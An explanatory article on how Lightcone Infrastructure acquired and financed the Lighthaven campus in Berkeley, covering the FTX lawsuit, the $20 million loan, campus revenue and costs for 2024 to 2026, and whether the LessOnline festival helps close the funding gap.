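# LessOnline and Lightcone Infrastructure's plan for Lighthaven

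## How Lightcone came to own a conference campus, 2021 to 2023

LessOnline is a yearly festival for bloggers and their readers. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has run it since 2024 at Lighthaven, a former hotel that Lightcone turned into a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet. Most festivals rent a venue for a few days, but Lightcone owes about $1 million a year on its loan for Lighthaven, whether or not the campus is in use. LessOnline is therefore both a gathering of writers and one way Lightcone uses an expensive property, and its purpose and accounts are hard to judge without knowing how Lightcone came to own the campus.

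Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone, which grew out of the team that runs LessWrong. LessWrong is an online forum where people post long essays about how to reason well and, increasingly, about artificial intelligence. The people who met through it and related blogs make up the rationalist community. Many of them believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and some work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent this. Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI safety research.

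In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising post from late 2024, Habryka estimated that advertising on LessWrong would bring in about $40,000 a year, while the site costs more than $1 million a year to run. Donors pay the difference. Lighthaven was the only large project for which Habryka expected paying clients to cover a substantial part of the cost.

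### From a website to an office

Lightcone became interested in buildings in mid-2021. The team regularly interviewed LessWrong's users, and according to Lightcone Infrastructure, more and more of them named the same two obstacles: finding collaborators and getting good, detailed feedback on their work. Habryka thought both mattered more to intellectual progress than anything the team could fix with another website feature. A year of pandemic lockdowns had just removed most occasions for meeting collaborators or talking through a draft, and Habryka saw an opportunity to build better meeting places than had existed before.

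This reason is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Habryka did not say how many interviews there were, and he described them three years later, in a post asking for money to keep the campus going. People who agree to talk to a website's developers are also likely to be its heaviest users, who may feel the lack of company more than casual readers do.

The team's first attempt was the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley that opened in August 2021 for people working on AI risk, rationality and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000, for a total of roughly $1.3 million a year, not counting Lightcone's staff time. The team estimated that 500 to 600 people used the space, including guests and partygoers. Three organizations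 had their main office there, and participants in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, worked there for free.

In January 2023 the team told members that the Offices would close by the end of March. Lightcone also dropped its original plan to move them to the hotel it had bought two months earlier. Habryka's reason was that he had lost faith that the people in the Offices were, on the whole, making the world safer. Helping all of them work faster made sense only if they were. He had begun to doubt this in 2022, partly because he worried that people concerned about AI had done a great deal to speed up its development. Then, in November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the biggest donors to effective altruism, collapsed amid fraud.

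Ben Pace, another member of the team, had more practical complaints. Pace said that running an office meant providing the same basic service to the same people, which left little room to experiment. Members had also done less for one another than Pace had hoped, and few new projects had come from people who did not already know each other well. Pace thought something like an ongoing festival would be better, with events, workshops and retreats for different audiences and perhaps a small office on the side. That is close to what Lighthaven became. Pace's complaints also count against the simplest reading of the user interviews, since Lightcone had brought hundreds of people who wanted collaborators into one office and, by Pace's account, few collaborations followed.

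### Buying the Rose Garden Inn

Lightcone completed its purchase of the hotel, the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, on November 4, 2022, for $16.5 million, and then spent about a year renovating it. Lightcone Infrastructure puts the cost of the renovation at about $6 million. Habryka has elsewhere given a total of $7 million to $8 million, but that includes about $1.2 million for a neighboring property, so the figures roughly agree. The team that had built LessWrong managed the construction itself. It found much more water and mold damage than it had expected, which pushed the cost toward the top of Habryka's range.

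A loan covered the purchase price and about $3.5 million of the renovation. Most of the rest came from two grantmakers, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. Habryka wrote that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023, after paying the renovation bills, and stayed in the red until around the third quarter of that year.

The question of whether FTX helped to buy the campus went to court. According to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), FTX Trading and four related companies sued on May 13, 2024, in a side case to the main FTX bankruptcy in Delaware, number 22-11068. The defendants included Lightcone, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for its workshops on reasoning. CFAR was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, meaning that Lightcone operated under CFAR's legal status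 as a registered charity.

FTX's lawyers alleged that its charitable foundation had wired $500,000 to a title company in July 2022 and another $500,000 in August as a deposit on the hotel. They described the money as a loan that nobody had repaid. They also wanted back about $4 million in grants that FTX had made to Lightcone, which brought the total claim to about $5 million. Habryka agreed that FTX had covered the deposit but said that Lightcone never owned it. The title company was due to return it to FTX just as FTX went bankrupt, a week after the sale closed, and nobody was left there to collect it. Habryka said that Lightcone had spent nearly all of the grant money on the work FTX wanted to support, mostly the Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports that Habryka flatly denied that any FTX money went into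 the purchase.

The two sides differ less than the headlines suggest, since both accept that FTX put up the deposit, which helped Lightcone secure the hotel even if the purchase money came from elsewhere. Grants for the Offices and the website also freed other money that Lightcone could spend on construction. The case ended in a settlement, and Lightcone says it returned around half of what FTX had given. FTX's larger influence may have been on Lightcone's ambitions. Habryka recalls that FTX encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and says this is why the original plan never required the campus to break even.

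### The loan

The lender was Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company that belongs to Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and funds a good deal of AI safety work. Early on, a forum user found the company in the Alameda County Recorder's entry for the hotel and asked about it in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*. FTX's lawyers later said in their complaint that Slimrock had lent $20 million for the purchase and renovation, secured by a deed of trust and an assignment of rents. In California a deed of trust works like a mortgage, in that the lender can have the property sold if the borrower defaults. An assignment of rents gives the lender a claim on the property's rental income. Habryka has separately described a $20 million mortgage from Tallinn, which matches the complaint.

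CFAR's tax returns fit this account. According to ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, CFAR's total liabilities rose from $1.15 million at the end of 2021 to $21.4 million at the end of 2022. The returns do not confirm the exact size of the loan, because they combine all secured debts and CFAR already had some debt before the purchase.

Lightcone pays about $1 million a year on its $20 million loan and calls the payment interest, which would make the rate 5%. Some critics argue that the loan is interest-free and that Lightcone is repaying it in installments, since twenty payments of $1 million add up to exactly the amount borrowed. If they are right, Lightcone would own the campus outright after twenty years instead of still owing the full $20 million.

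The tax returns suggest that, as Lightcone says, the payments of about $1 million a year are interest. Intellispect, which republishes data from nonprofits' returns, shows that CFAR reported $1,086,694 of interest expense for 2023 and $21.87 million of secured debt at the end of that year. CFAR's total liabilities had been only $21.4 million a year earlier, so its secured debt must have grown by at least roughly half a million dollars during 2023. If CFAR had been paying off $1 million of principal a year, the balance would normally have fallen. Civic Intelligence's figures put the secured debt below $21 million at the end of 2024, even though Lightcone had postponed that year's payment, so something else must also affect the balance. Interest is still the more likely explanation, but only the loan agreement could settle the rate and the date the principal is due.

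Selling the property might not recover the lender's full loan. Habryka has valued the renovated property at about $20 million, the same as the loan, reasoning that another operator could run it as a venue for weddings and corporate events. A buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel would discard most of the improvements and might pay only about $15 million.

### What the campus was supposed to earn

Habryka's budget for the first year after the purchase included $1 million of income from renting space to allied organizations, about enough to cover the loan payment and nothing else. The original projection, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, was that donors would have to make up a shortfall of about $1 million every year. By the 2023 fundraising season Habryka was somewhat more hopeful:

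| | Forecast for 2024 | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, utilities and property taxes | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Annual loan payment | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rental income | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Shortfall for donors to cover | $800,000 | $600,000 |

Lightcone had little track record to support these numbers. ProPublica lists CFAR's rental income as $19,000 in 2022 and $457,253 in 2023. The 2023 figure is net of any rental expenses and covers a year in which the campus was under construction for months, so it is a poor guide to what a finished Lighthaven could earn. But it does show that rental income still had to grow a lot.

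After the renovation, Lightcone Infrastructure opened the campus to general bookings. It advertised seven buildings and more than thirty bedrooms, and offered to help with anything from a dinner for fifteen to a conference for over a thousand. Retreats and conferences would cost roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, and parties $25 to $75 per person. At those rates, a three-day conference for 200 people would have cost roughly $60,000 to $150,000 before catering.

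These prices were starting points for negotiation. Groups whose work Lightcone thought was good for the world could get large discounts or free use of the space. A client whose next best venue would cost much more might pay above the listed price. Lightcone was open about this and said it did not expect to make much profit. One staff member added in the comments that Lightcone was happy to rent to people of any worldview, and that sharing Lightcone's views mattered mainly for who got the limited subsidies.

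By 2024 Lightcone had replaced bargaining with a formula for many of the organizations it already knew. The organizer named the highest price at which it would still choose Lighthaven over its next best option. Lightcone estimated its marginal cost, the extra expense of hosting that event, and the price was the midpoint of the two figures. If an event cost Lightcone $40,000 to host and was worth $80,000 to the organizer, the organizer paid $60,000. Lightcone reports that organizers on average valued their events at about twice the marginal cost, as in this example.

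On those terms, Lightcone keeps a third of each payment after covering the cost of the event. It would then need about $3 million of bookings a year to produce the $1 million for the loan, and more if some of the upkeep isn't included in the marginal costs. The 2023 forecasts assumed about a third of that booking income.

This is why "breaking even" can mean two things at Lighthaven. An event breaks even when its income covers the costs that Lightcone charges to it, such as food, equipment and temporary staff. The campus breaks even when a year's income, without donations, covers its running costs and the annual loan payment. An event that only breaks even contributes nothing toward the campus breaking even. An event's result also depends on which costs Lightcone counts. The loan payment averages about $2,700 a day, and an event's accounts can look healthy just because they leave that out.

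## The first LessOnline and the plan to break even, 2024

LessOnline began as a companion to Manifest, a festival run by the online prediction market company Manifold. Manifold held the first Manifest at Lighthaven in 2023. Raemon (2024), who helped organize LessOnline, recalls in *some thoughts on LessOnline* that Manifold asked to come back the next year and suggested adding a summer camp before or after the festival. Raemon writes that Lightcone then decided to run a related conference one weekend earlier and fill the days in between.

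LessOnline ran from May 31 to June 2, 2024, followed by Summer Camp during the week and Manifest from June 7 to 9, making ten days of events in a row. According to *Come to Manifest 2024*, Manifold was aiming for 500 to 700 people. Summer Camp was a loose program of shared work, games, workshops and a course on trading, and Lightcone had sold about 100 tickets for it some weeks in advance. Holding the events back to back suited a venue with a large fixed loan payment, because people who had flown in for one weekend could pay to stay for the week.

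### Writers, tickets and an empty schedule

In *LessOnline (May 31—June 2, Berkeley, CA)*, Pace (2024) set the ticket price at $400 minus one cent for each point of the buyer's LessWrong karma, the score users earn from votes on their posts and comments. A regular with 5,000 points saved $50. The base price rose to $500 in mid-May. Lightcone also invited more than 100 writers to attend for free, and most of them came. They included LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, the economist Scott Sumner and the philosopher Agnes Callard.

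The famous names helped to sell tickets, but the way Lightcone advertised them bothered some people. The festival's website listed writers who had only been invited alongside those who had accepted, distinguishing the two groups by color. One of the confirmed writers, who posts as Elizabeth, found this misleading and mildly manipulative, but worried less after most readers said the list was clear. Raemon also thought it mildly manipulative, though not enough to push for a change. Another LessWrong user was less inclined to attend after learning that others had free invitations. Pace replied that being open about the invitations had helped to get the festival started and showed what kind of writing it was for.

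Manifest (2024) called LessOnline an "unconference", meaning that the participants provide most of the program. One attendee writes in *Reflections on Less Online* that the schedule started out mostly empty and anyone could add a session. The attendee had never chosen to speak in public before, but gave two talks during the week, one on modifying old video games and one on everything wrong with modern technology. Other sessions covered editing, AI alignment and genetics, and there was a puzzle hunt and a dance party. The attendee was used to fan conventions, where most of the time was spent listening to speakers, but at LessOnline more of it was spent talking to people in the common areas.

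Pace's *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread* listed three groups that the festival was meant to bring together: people trying to improve their own reasoning, bloggers who try to work out a view of the world in public, and readers and writers of "rational fiction", in which characters solve problems by thinking carefully in a world with consistent rules. Pace thought long, earnest writing like these bloggers' had been central to the internet before social media. Raemon compared the festival to a family reunion for the blogs that LessWrong had grown out of, and hoped that a gathering of 200 to 400 people could have something like the atmosphere of Lightcone's private retreats for about 60. Neither presented the festival as a way to make money for the campus.

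The organizers were not sure there would be a second LessOnline, either. When a reader asked how likely that was, Pace went from 80% to 50% to 99% to 30% in a single sentence. The chances depended on how good the first one was, whether Lightcone could raise enough money, and whether the team would still want to spend a few months of staff time on another.

### What the festival earned

Lightcone did not publish a total attendance figure. According to *LessOnline 2025* (2025), its announcement of the following year's festival, Lightcone sold more than 300 tickets on top of the free invitations, which suggests that at least 350 people came, and perhaps 400 or more. Half were from California. On average people rated the event 8.7 out of 10, and 75% said they would come again. The most common complaints were crowding and difficulty finding people for one-to-one conversations. Pace had said beforehand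 that the venue could fit about 700, so the crowding probably came from popular sessions in small rooms.

Habryka later wrote that Lightcone had made "some basic mistakes" in 2024 and only just broke even, but he did not say what the mistakes were. The published complaints, such as full bathrooms and a schedule that was hard to use on a phone, do not explain the weak finances.

The ticket prices suggest the budget was tight. Three hundred tickets at $400 to $500 would have brought in $120,000 to $150,000 before karma discounts, excluding beds and other extras. The lowest conference rate in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* was about $100 per person per day, so an outside client with 400 guests would have owed around $120,000 for three days, before catering. Ticket sales would have covered that rent and little else. Unless the extras brought in a lot, LessOnline probably broke even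 only because Lightcone charged it little or nothing for the campus.

Staff time is also missing. A member of Lightcone's team who posts as kave understood that the festival had broken even before counting staff time, and had lost money once it was included. Lightcone's budget for the next year comes to about $230,000 per core employee, or roughly $19,000 a month, including taxes, insurance and office costs. At that rate, three or four months of work would have cost around $60,000 to $75,000, or less if the people doing it were on the reduced pay Lightcone introduced that year.

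However, the accounts may miss some donations that the festival prompted. One donor wanted to give Lightcone money after the festival but couldn't find out how, and set up a small monthly donation when somebody posted the link (*Reflections on Less Online*). Another mentioned enjoying LessOnline when giving to Lightcone's fundraiser that winter. Two examples do not show that the festival raised much this way, but a gathering of LessWrong's most loyal readers is a plausible place to find donors.

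### Why Lightcone needed the money

By then Lightcone had lost most of its large funders. It reports that its most important funders in the preceding years were FTX's Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Settling with the bankrupt FTX's estate cost Lightcone $1.7 million, plus legal fees equal to about 15% of everything FTX had given it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funded many of Open Philanthropy's grants but would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. It had ruled out projects that do almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work, and that clearly covered LessOnline, a festival for LessWrong's readers and favorite bloggers.

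Habryka blamed concerns about Moskovitz's reputation, and said most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly backed this up. Rose thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, but had no strong view on Lightcone's other current projects. Open Philanthropy had never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and Rose did not know what it would have decided.

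The Survival and Flourishing Fund was still making grants, but Lightcone could expect only half as much from it. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor and Lighthaven's lender, had paid for the FTX settlement together with the fund's parent organization, and they treated part of the payment as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expected to withhold half of each grant the fund's evaluators recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, which would take about $2.6 million in recommendations. About half of the evaluators also usually had to sit out decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with its staff.

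Habryka estimated, very roughly, that all this left Lightcone with a sixth of its 2022 funding. Lightcone had also cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. In 2023 the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million, and Habryka gave about $300,000 at the end of that year. For six to eight months of 2024, the staff worked for about half their normal pay on average, and Habryka took no salary.

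At the start of December 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and was asking for $3 million to get through the next twelve months. Most of the $3 million was for the campus loan. Lightcone had postponed its November 2024 payment to March 2025, so two payments of $1 million fell in that period. Habryka said missing them would mean something close to bankruptcy. Lightcone had little left to cut, because dismissing a third of the core staff and all the specialist programmers would have reduced spending by only about 20%.

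### The campus accounts

Habryka's plan was for Lighthaven to stop needing donations in 2025 and then start paying for Lightcone's other work:

| | Reported for 2024 | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, staffing, improvements and taxes | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Annual loan payment | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Revenue | $1,800,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Shortfall for donors to cover | $800,000 | $0 |

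Habryka presented 2024 as much better than expected, and this was true of demand. The campus earned $800,000 more than he had forecast, even though it was out of use for a substantial part of the year. But it also cost $800,000 more to run, so the shortfall matched his prediction from a year earlier. Some of the extra spending went into improvements that might bring in bookings later. The 2024 figures also include the loan payment that Lightcone had postponed. Excluding that payment, the campus took in about $200,000 more than it spent.

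Habryka expected revenue to grow by 44% in 2025 with no increase in running costs. He thought some of the 2024 costs would not recur, and saw plenty of waste to cut. There was some reason to expect more bookings, since every annual conference at Lighthaven had wanted to return and more groups were asking for dates than Lightcone could fit in.

The forecast seems to leave out the core team's work on the campus, just as the festival's accounts did. Habryka guessed that about 65% of the core team's time would go to LessWrong. kave assigned the other 35% to Lighthaven, which came to about $490,000 of a $1.4 million staff bill, and added it to the costs that Habryka expected the campus to cover. That share may be too high, because Lightcone has other projects. But if the estimate is close, a campus that broke even on paper would still use almost half a million dollars of donor-funded staff time.

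### What Lighthaven is worth to its clients

Habryka also argued that the campus could be worth funding even if it lost money, using the pricing formula for organizations Lightcone already knew. Under that formula, the average client valued an event at twice its marginal cost and paid $150 for every $200 of value, so the value was 1.33 times the revenue. Habryka applied this ratio to all of Lighthaven's expected revenue for the next twelve months, about $2.8 million, and got about $3.72 million of value. He concluded that anyone who thinks the organizations that use Lighthaven are worth funding should think Lighthaven is worth funding as long as it costs less than $3.72 million over that period.

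The campus passes the test easily with forecast costs of $2.6 million, but the estimate adds little when revenue covers costs. Clients don't knowingly pay more than an event is worth to them, so if their payments cover all the costs, the value they report must too. The estimate only matters in a year when Lighthaven loses money. The campus would have failed in 2024, when revenue of $1.8 million implied $2.4 million of value, against costs of $2.6 million.

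The estimate also relies on clients' own valuations of their events, which they had a reason to understate because each extra dollar of value they reported raised their price by fifty cents. Many raised their estimates after the event, which suggests that the real ratio is higher. But these organizations had existing ties to Lightcone and may have been generous to a venue they wanted to keep open. The exact ratio doesn't change the answer much. If clients valued their events at only one and a half times the marginal cost, $2.8 million of revenue would still mean $3.36 million of value.

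The bigger assumption is that this value does some good. The amount a client would pay shows how useful the venue is to that client, but that usefulness benefits the world only if the event was worth holding, and donors will disagree about that. Habryka also applied the ratio to clients who had never used the formula, including those who rented Lighthaven on ordinary commercial terms.

None of this measures the value of LessOnline, because Lightcone is both the landlord and the organizer, so no outside client can name a maximum price. Ticket sales show that more than 300 people thought the festival was worth at least what they paid, but not how much more they would have paid, and the invited writers paid nothing. Lightcone could have asked attendees the most they would have paid, as it asked its clients, and compared the total with what another group would have paid for the same weekend.

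Lightcone also needed better terms than the formula's to reach its forecast. Hosting events took two thirds of revenue, which at $2.6 million would be about $1.7 million, more than the $1.6 million budget for running the campus. Lightcone therefore had to charge more or spend less on hosting events. One commenter urged it to charge regular clients almost the most they would pay, since they would lose the venue if Lightcone went bankrupt. Habryka replied that Lightcone had already moved to more ordinary bargaining. He wasn't sure this had gotten it a larger share, but he expected to raise prices in 2025 because demand was so high.

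### The risk to LessWrong

Some donors cared about LessWrong and saw Lighthaven as a threat to it. One gave $500 and said they would have given more if the campus's costs had not seemed likely to endanger the website. Habryka thought this was backwards, because he expected the campus to gain or lose only about $100,000 in 2025, excluding the postponed loan payment, while LessWrong and Lightcone's other work needed donations every year. According to kave's estimate, slightly less than half of the $3 million would go to Lighthaven, as would much less than half of what Lightcone raised in later years.

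kave still thought the worry was reasonable. Many of Lighthaven's costs are hard to avoid, so a bad year there could endanger everything Lightcone does, and Lightcone might someday decide to run the campus at a loss because it thought the benefits were worth it. But kave expected the team to keep designing its events at Lighthaven to pay their own way, and gave the LessOnline tickets as an example.

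LessOnline is a weak example because, by kave's account, it lost money once staff time was included. Habryka's answer is also about a normal year, while the donor was worried about a bad one. If revenue had stayed at its 2024 level, the campus would have needed another $800,000 from many of the same people who keep LessWrong running. Habryka said there was no real way to separate the campus from the website, so donors could not protect the website by giving only to it. Lightcone can slow down work on a website when money is short, but it can delay a loan payment only if the lender agrees.

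So far the lender has been patient, and Tallinn is probably less likely than a bank to force a sale. But he is also the main donor behind the only large fund still supporting Lightcone. If he had less money to give, or lost confidence in the project, Lightcone could lose its biggest remaining grants when it also needed more time to repay the loan.

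## A small profit for the festival and a remaining gap for the campus, 2025 and 2026

In its December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that LessOnline had made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 in its second year and drawn over 600 people, the most at any Lightcone event up to then. The festival took only about half as much of the core team's time as in 2024.

A copy of Lighthaven's website gives a lower attendance than Lightcone's figure of 600. It describes LessOnline as a festival of "400+ people" and puts LessOnline and Manifest together at more than 600 each summer. The copy dates from after the 2025 festival, since it mentions Inkhaven, a writing residency that Lightcone first ran that November, but the attendance numbers may be older. The number of feedback forms makes the higher figure more likely. Lightcone received 360, which would be 60% of 600 attendees but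 90% of 400, and very few events get forms back from 90% of their guests. Lightcone doesn't say whether the 600 includes staff and volunteers.

Habryka also doesn't say whether he subtracted the cost of the core team's time from the profit. In 2024, that cost turned breaking even into a loss. If the team's work on the first festival cost roughly $60,000 to $75,000, half as much work would have cost $30,000 to $38,000. Subtracting that would still leave a profit of between $12,000 and $70,000, so the festival's finances improved either way.

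### The campus accounts for 2025

The campus did not break even, although Habryka had forecast that it would:

| | Forecast for 2025 | Reported for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs, including property tax | $1,600,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Annual loan payment | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Revenue | $2,600,000 | $3,200,000 |
| Shortfall for donors to cover | $0 | $400,000 |

Revenue was $600,000 higher than Habryka had expected, but costs were $1 million higher. Much the same had happened in 2024. From 2024 to 2025, revenue rose by $1.4 million and running costs by $1 million. About 70 cents of each extra dollar therefore went to running the campus, close to the two thirds that Lightcone's pricing formula implied. If costs kept rising in that proportion, Lightcone would need another $1.4 million of revenue to close a gap of $400,000.

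The campus got closer to paying for itself. Not counting the loan payment, it took in about $600,000 more than it spent, up from $200,000 in 2024.

Around $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, and if it gets one, it will also get back the tax it paid while waiting. It applied a little over a year before the December post, and Habryka says such applications take two to three years, so a decision could come between late 2026 and late 2027. Habryka says that with the refund the campus would have basically broken even in 2025, though on his rounded figures it would still be about $100,000 short. The $300,000 is three to six times LessOnline's profit, so the tax decision matters more to the campus than the festival does.

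The table also leaves out the loan payment that Lightcone postponed from 2024 and made in 2025. With that payment included, the campus used about $1.4 million of donations in 2025. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects used about $1.7 million, for a total of $3.1 million.

Lightcone's figures for 2025 don't all agree. Elsewhere in the December post, Habryka projected event revenue of about $3.1 million for the year, not $3.2 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a donation page that went up before the post, puts the support for Lighthaven "last year" at around $500,000 instead of $400,000. These may be the same discrepancy, because costs of $3.6 million and revenue of $3.1 million leave a gap of $500,000. "Last year" could also mean 2024, but an early estimate for 2025 seems more likely, because the 2024 accounts show either a shortfall of $800,000 or, without the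 postponed loan payment, a surplus of $200,000.

Habryka also updated his estimate of what the campus is worth to its clients. He applied the same ratio as before to the $3.1 million of revenue and got $4.12 million, which is more than the $3.6 million of costs. The value would still cover the costs if clients valued their events at only about 1.4 times the marginal cost, instead of twice.

### What the festival added

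Outside organizations put on almost all of Lighthaven's events in 2025. Lightcone organized only LessOnline and Inkhaven itself.

If the campus would otherwise have stood empty that weekend, the profit from LessOnline, a three-day event, reduced the amount Lightcone had to raise by $50,000 to $100,000, enough to cover 18 to 37 days of the loan payment. If that profit is part of the campus accounts, the gap would have been $450,000 to $500,000 without the festival, so LessOnline closed between 11% and 20% of it. If Lightcone instead counted the profit with its other projects, the campus gap would have been $400,000 with or without the festival, but those projects would have needed less from donors.

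But without LessOnline, the campus might not have been empty that weekend. 2025 was Lighthaven's busiest year, and Habryka had written a year earlier that more groups were asking for dates than Lightcone could fit in. If one of them wanted the LessOnline weekend, the festival's opportunity cost was the rent that group would have paid.

Lightcone did count this cost for Inkhaven. Forty-one writers came to Lighthaven for all of November 2025 to publish a blog post every day. Inkhaven brought in $2,000 to $4,000 per resident, although around half of them needed financial assistance. Sponsors added about $75,000. If the range applies to all 41 writers, total income was about $157,000 to $239,000. Habryka says the program's income came quite close to covering its labor and venue costs.

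The residency also kept much of the campus busy for a month. Lightcone still hosted one large unrelated conference on one weekend, but Habryka thought it could probably have booked at least a few smaller events if the space had been free. He estimated that Inkhaven had cost Lightcone around $50,000 on net, mainly because of these lost rentals. The cost would have been a little higher if one person who worked on the program had not given up their salary, which they valued at about $10,000.

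Habryka does not say whether he subtracted lost rentals from LessOnline's profit. He probably didn't, since "profit" normally means income minus expenses, and he explained the adjustment when he made it for Inkhaven. The two results are therefore probably measured differently, and their sum, between nothing and $50,000, is not a reliable figure for what Lightcone's own events earned in 2025.

A rough comparison shows how large the missing cost could be. It uses LessOnline's ticket prices for 2026 and the rates of $100 to $250 per person per day in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*:

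| Illustration for 600 people over three days | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Festival tickets at $550 or $675 | $330,000 | $405,000 |
| Rent at $100 or $250 per person per day | $180,000 | $450,000 |

The estimated ticket income is higher than most of the rental range, but the estimate is too high because Lightcone lets many writers in for free. If 100 of the 600 attendees paid nothing, as in 2024, tickets would bring in $275,000 to $338,000. Lightcone also has to pay for the whole festival out of that money, while an outside client would pay for its own speakers and program.

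A better comparison is what Lightcone would have left after its costs. Under the pricing formula, Lightcone kept about a third of an average payment. A third of the rent in the table is $60,000 to $150,000, somewhat more than LessOnline's profit of $50,000 to $100,000. However, few organizations can bring 600 people to Berkeley on a particular weekend. A conference for 300 would pay half as much and leave Lightcone with $30,000 to $75,000, a little less than the festival's profit.

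This is an illustration, not an estimate of what Lightcone gave up, because it mixes 2025 attendance with 2026 ticket prices and older rental rates, and the one-third share comes from deals with organizations Lightcone already knew. Still, it suggests that LessOnline earned about as much as a decent outside booking would have. If Lightcone turned away such a booking, the festival may not have helped close the campus gap, even though it made a profit.

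### Higher prices and the loss of MATS

Lightcone held the third LessOnline from June 5 to 7, 2026. According to *LessOnline ticket sales are live* (2026), a ticket cost $550 until April 7 and $675 afterward. These prices were more than a third higher than the $400 and $500 Lightcone charged in 2024, before karma discounts. With 500 paying guests, the increase would bring in $75,000 to $88,000, about as much as the entire profit for 2025. Some of the increase may already have happened by 2025, in which case not all of this would be new income.

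Summer Camp again filled the days between LessOnline and Manifest, which ran from June 12 to 14. Lightcone sold bundles that combined the events, as well as All-Access tickets that started at $1,250 and rose to $1,500.

In *LessOnline 2026*, the blogger nomagicpill describes rooms that were often packed, along with some emptier sessions on obscure subjects. This suggests good attendance but doesn't show how many people came or what they paid. Lightcone doesn't appear to have published attendance or accounts for the 2026 festival, so it is unclear whether the higher prices raised profit. Dates for 2027 don't seem to be public either. That isn't necessarily a bad sign, since early tickets for 2026 were still on sale in March of that year.

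The campus faced a bigger change in 2026. In December 2025 Habryka wrote that MATS, the training program for AI safety researchers, was moving its summer program to a space of its own. MATS had paid Lighthaven about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the year's revenue, and had booked it for a total of five months.

Habryka expects this to increase Lighthaven's revenue in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost every other program. Its payments averaged roughly $8,000 a day. Five months have about 22 weekends, so Lightcone could replace the $1.2 million by hosting a three-day conference for about 180 people every weekend, even at its lowest advertised rate. The weekdays would be free for other clients.

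This is plausible if Lightcone can find enough conferences, but 22 bookings are much harder to arrange than one or two long ones. Each conference also needs its own planning, setup and cleaning, so higher revenue might not mean higher profit. Habryka acknowledged that Lightcone probably wouldn't complete the change in 2026. He now expected revenue to grow by only $100,000 to $200,000 that year, less than he had previously hoped.

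If costs stayed the same, growth of that size would reduce a $400,000 gap to between $200,000 and $300,000. If costs instead rose by 70 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, as they did in 2025, the gap would shrink by only $30,000 to $60,000. The property tax refund could still help the campus more than a year of extra bookings.

MATS's departure makes LessOnline easier to justify. When the campus is nearly full, holding the festival may mean losing a client who wanted that weekend. With several more months available, Lightcone can more often offer that client another date, which lowers the festival's opportunity cost.

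### How much donors still have to cover

Lightcone had less than a month of spending in the bank when it published the December 2025 post. The previous winter's fundraiser had raised a little over $2 million of the $3 million Lightcone asked for. Earlier in 2025, Lightcone was preparing to take out another loan, with a roughly $1 million property next to Lighthaven as collateral, when grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund covered the postponed payment. Habryka did not expect the EA Infrastructure Fund to give again, because its leadership was changing.

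For 2026, Lightcone hoped to raise $3 million but needed about $2 million to continue as before. With $1.4 million, it could survive by mortgaging the neighboring property. Habryka estimated that this would cost around $70,000 a year in interest, and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income because of restrictions on how Lightcone could use the building. The total is at least as much as LessOnline earned in 2025. If Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million and couldn't get firm promises of more, Habryka expected it to shut down and start selling Lighthaven. He said he would find a good place for LessWrong's content, but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget.

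If its gap stayed at around $400,000, the campus accounted for only about a fifth of the $2 million. Had Lighthaven broken even, Lightcone would still have been asking for about $1.6 million, mostly for LessWrong and its other work. Habryka had earlier hoped the campus would start to pay for those projects, but it was still far from doing so.

A few large donors can change Lightcone's finances more than the festival does. One person who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again, partly because they were unenthusiastic about most conferences and thought somebody else could run Lighthaven. Another donor and their spouse gave $100,000, about twice as much as the previous year. Each decision was worth at least as much to Lightcone as the festival's entire profit.

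The donation page showed $1,457,155 in June 2026, just above the amount Lightcone needed to survive but well below its $2 million goal. Lightcone probably raised more than this, since the page belongs to a single donation platform and Habryka had invited people with large cryptocurrency gifts or unusual assets to contact Lightcone directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also promised to add 12.5% to donations, up to $325,000. Lightcone doesn't seem to have published a final total. It stayed open and doesn't appear to have announced a fundraiser for 2027 by early December 2026.

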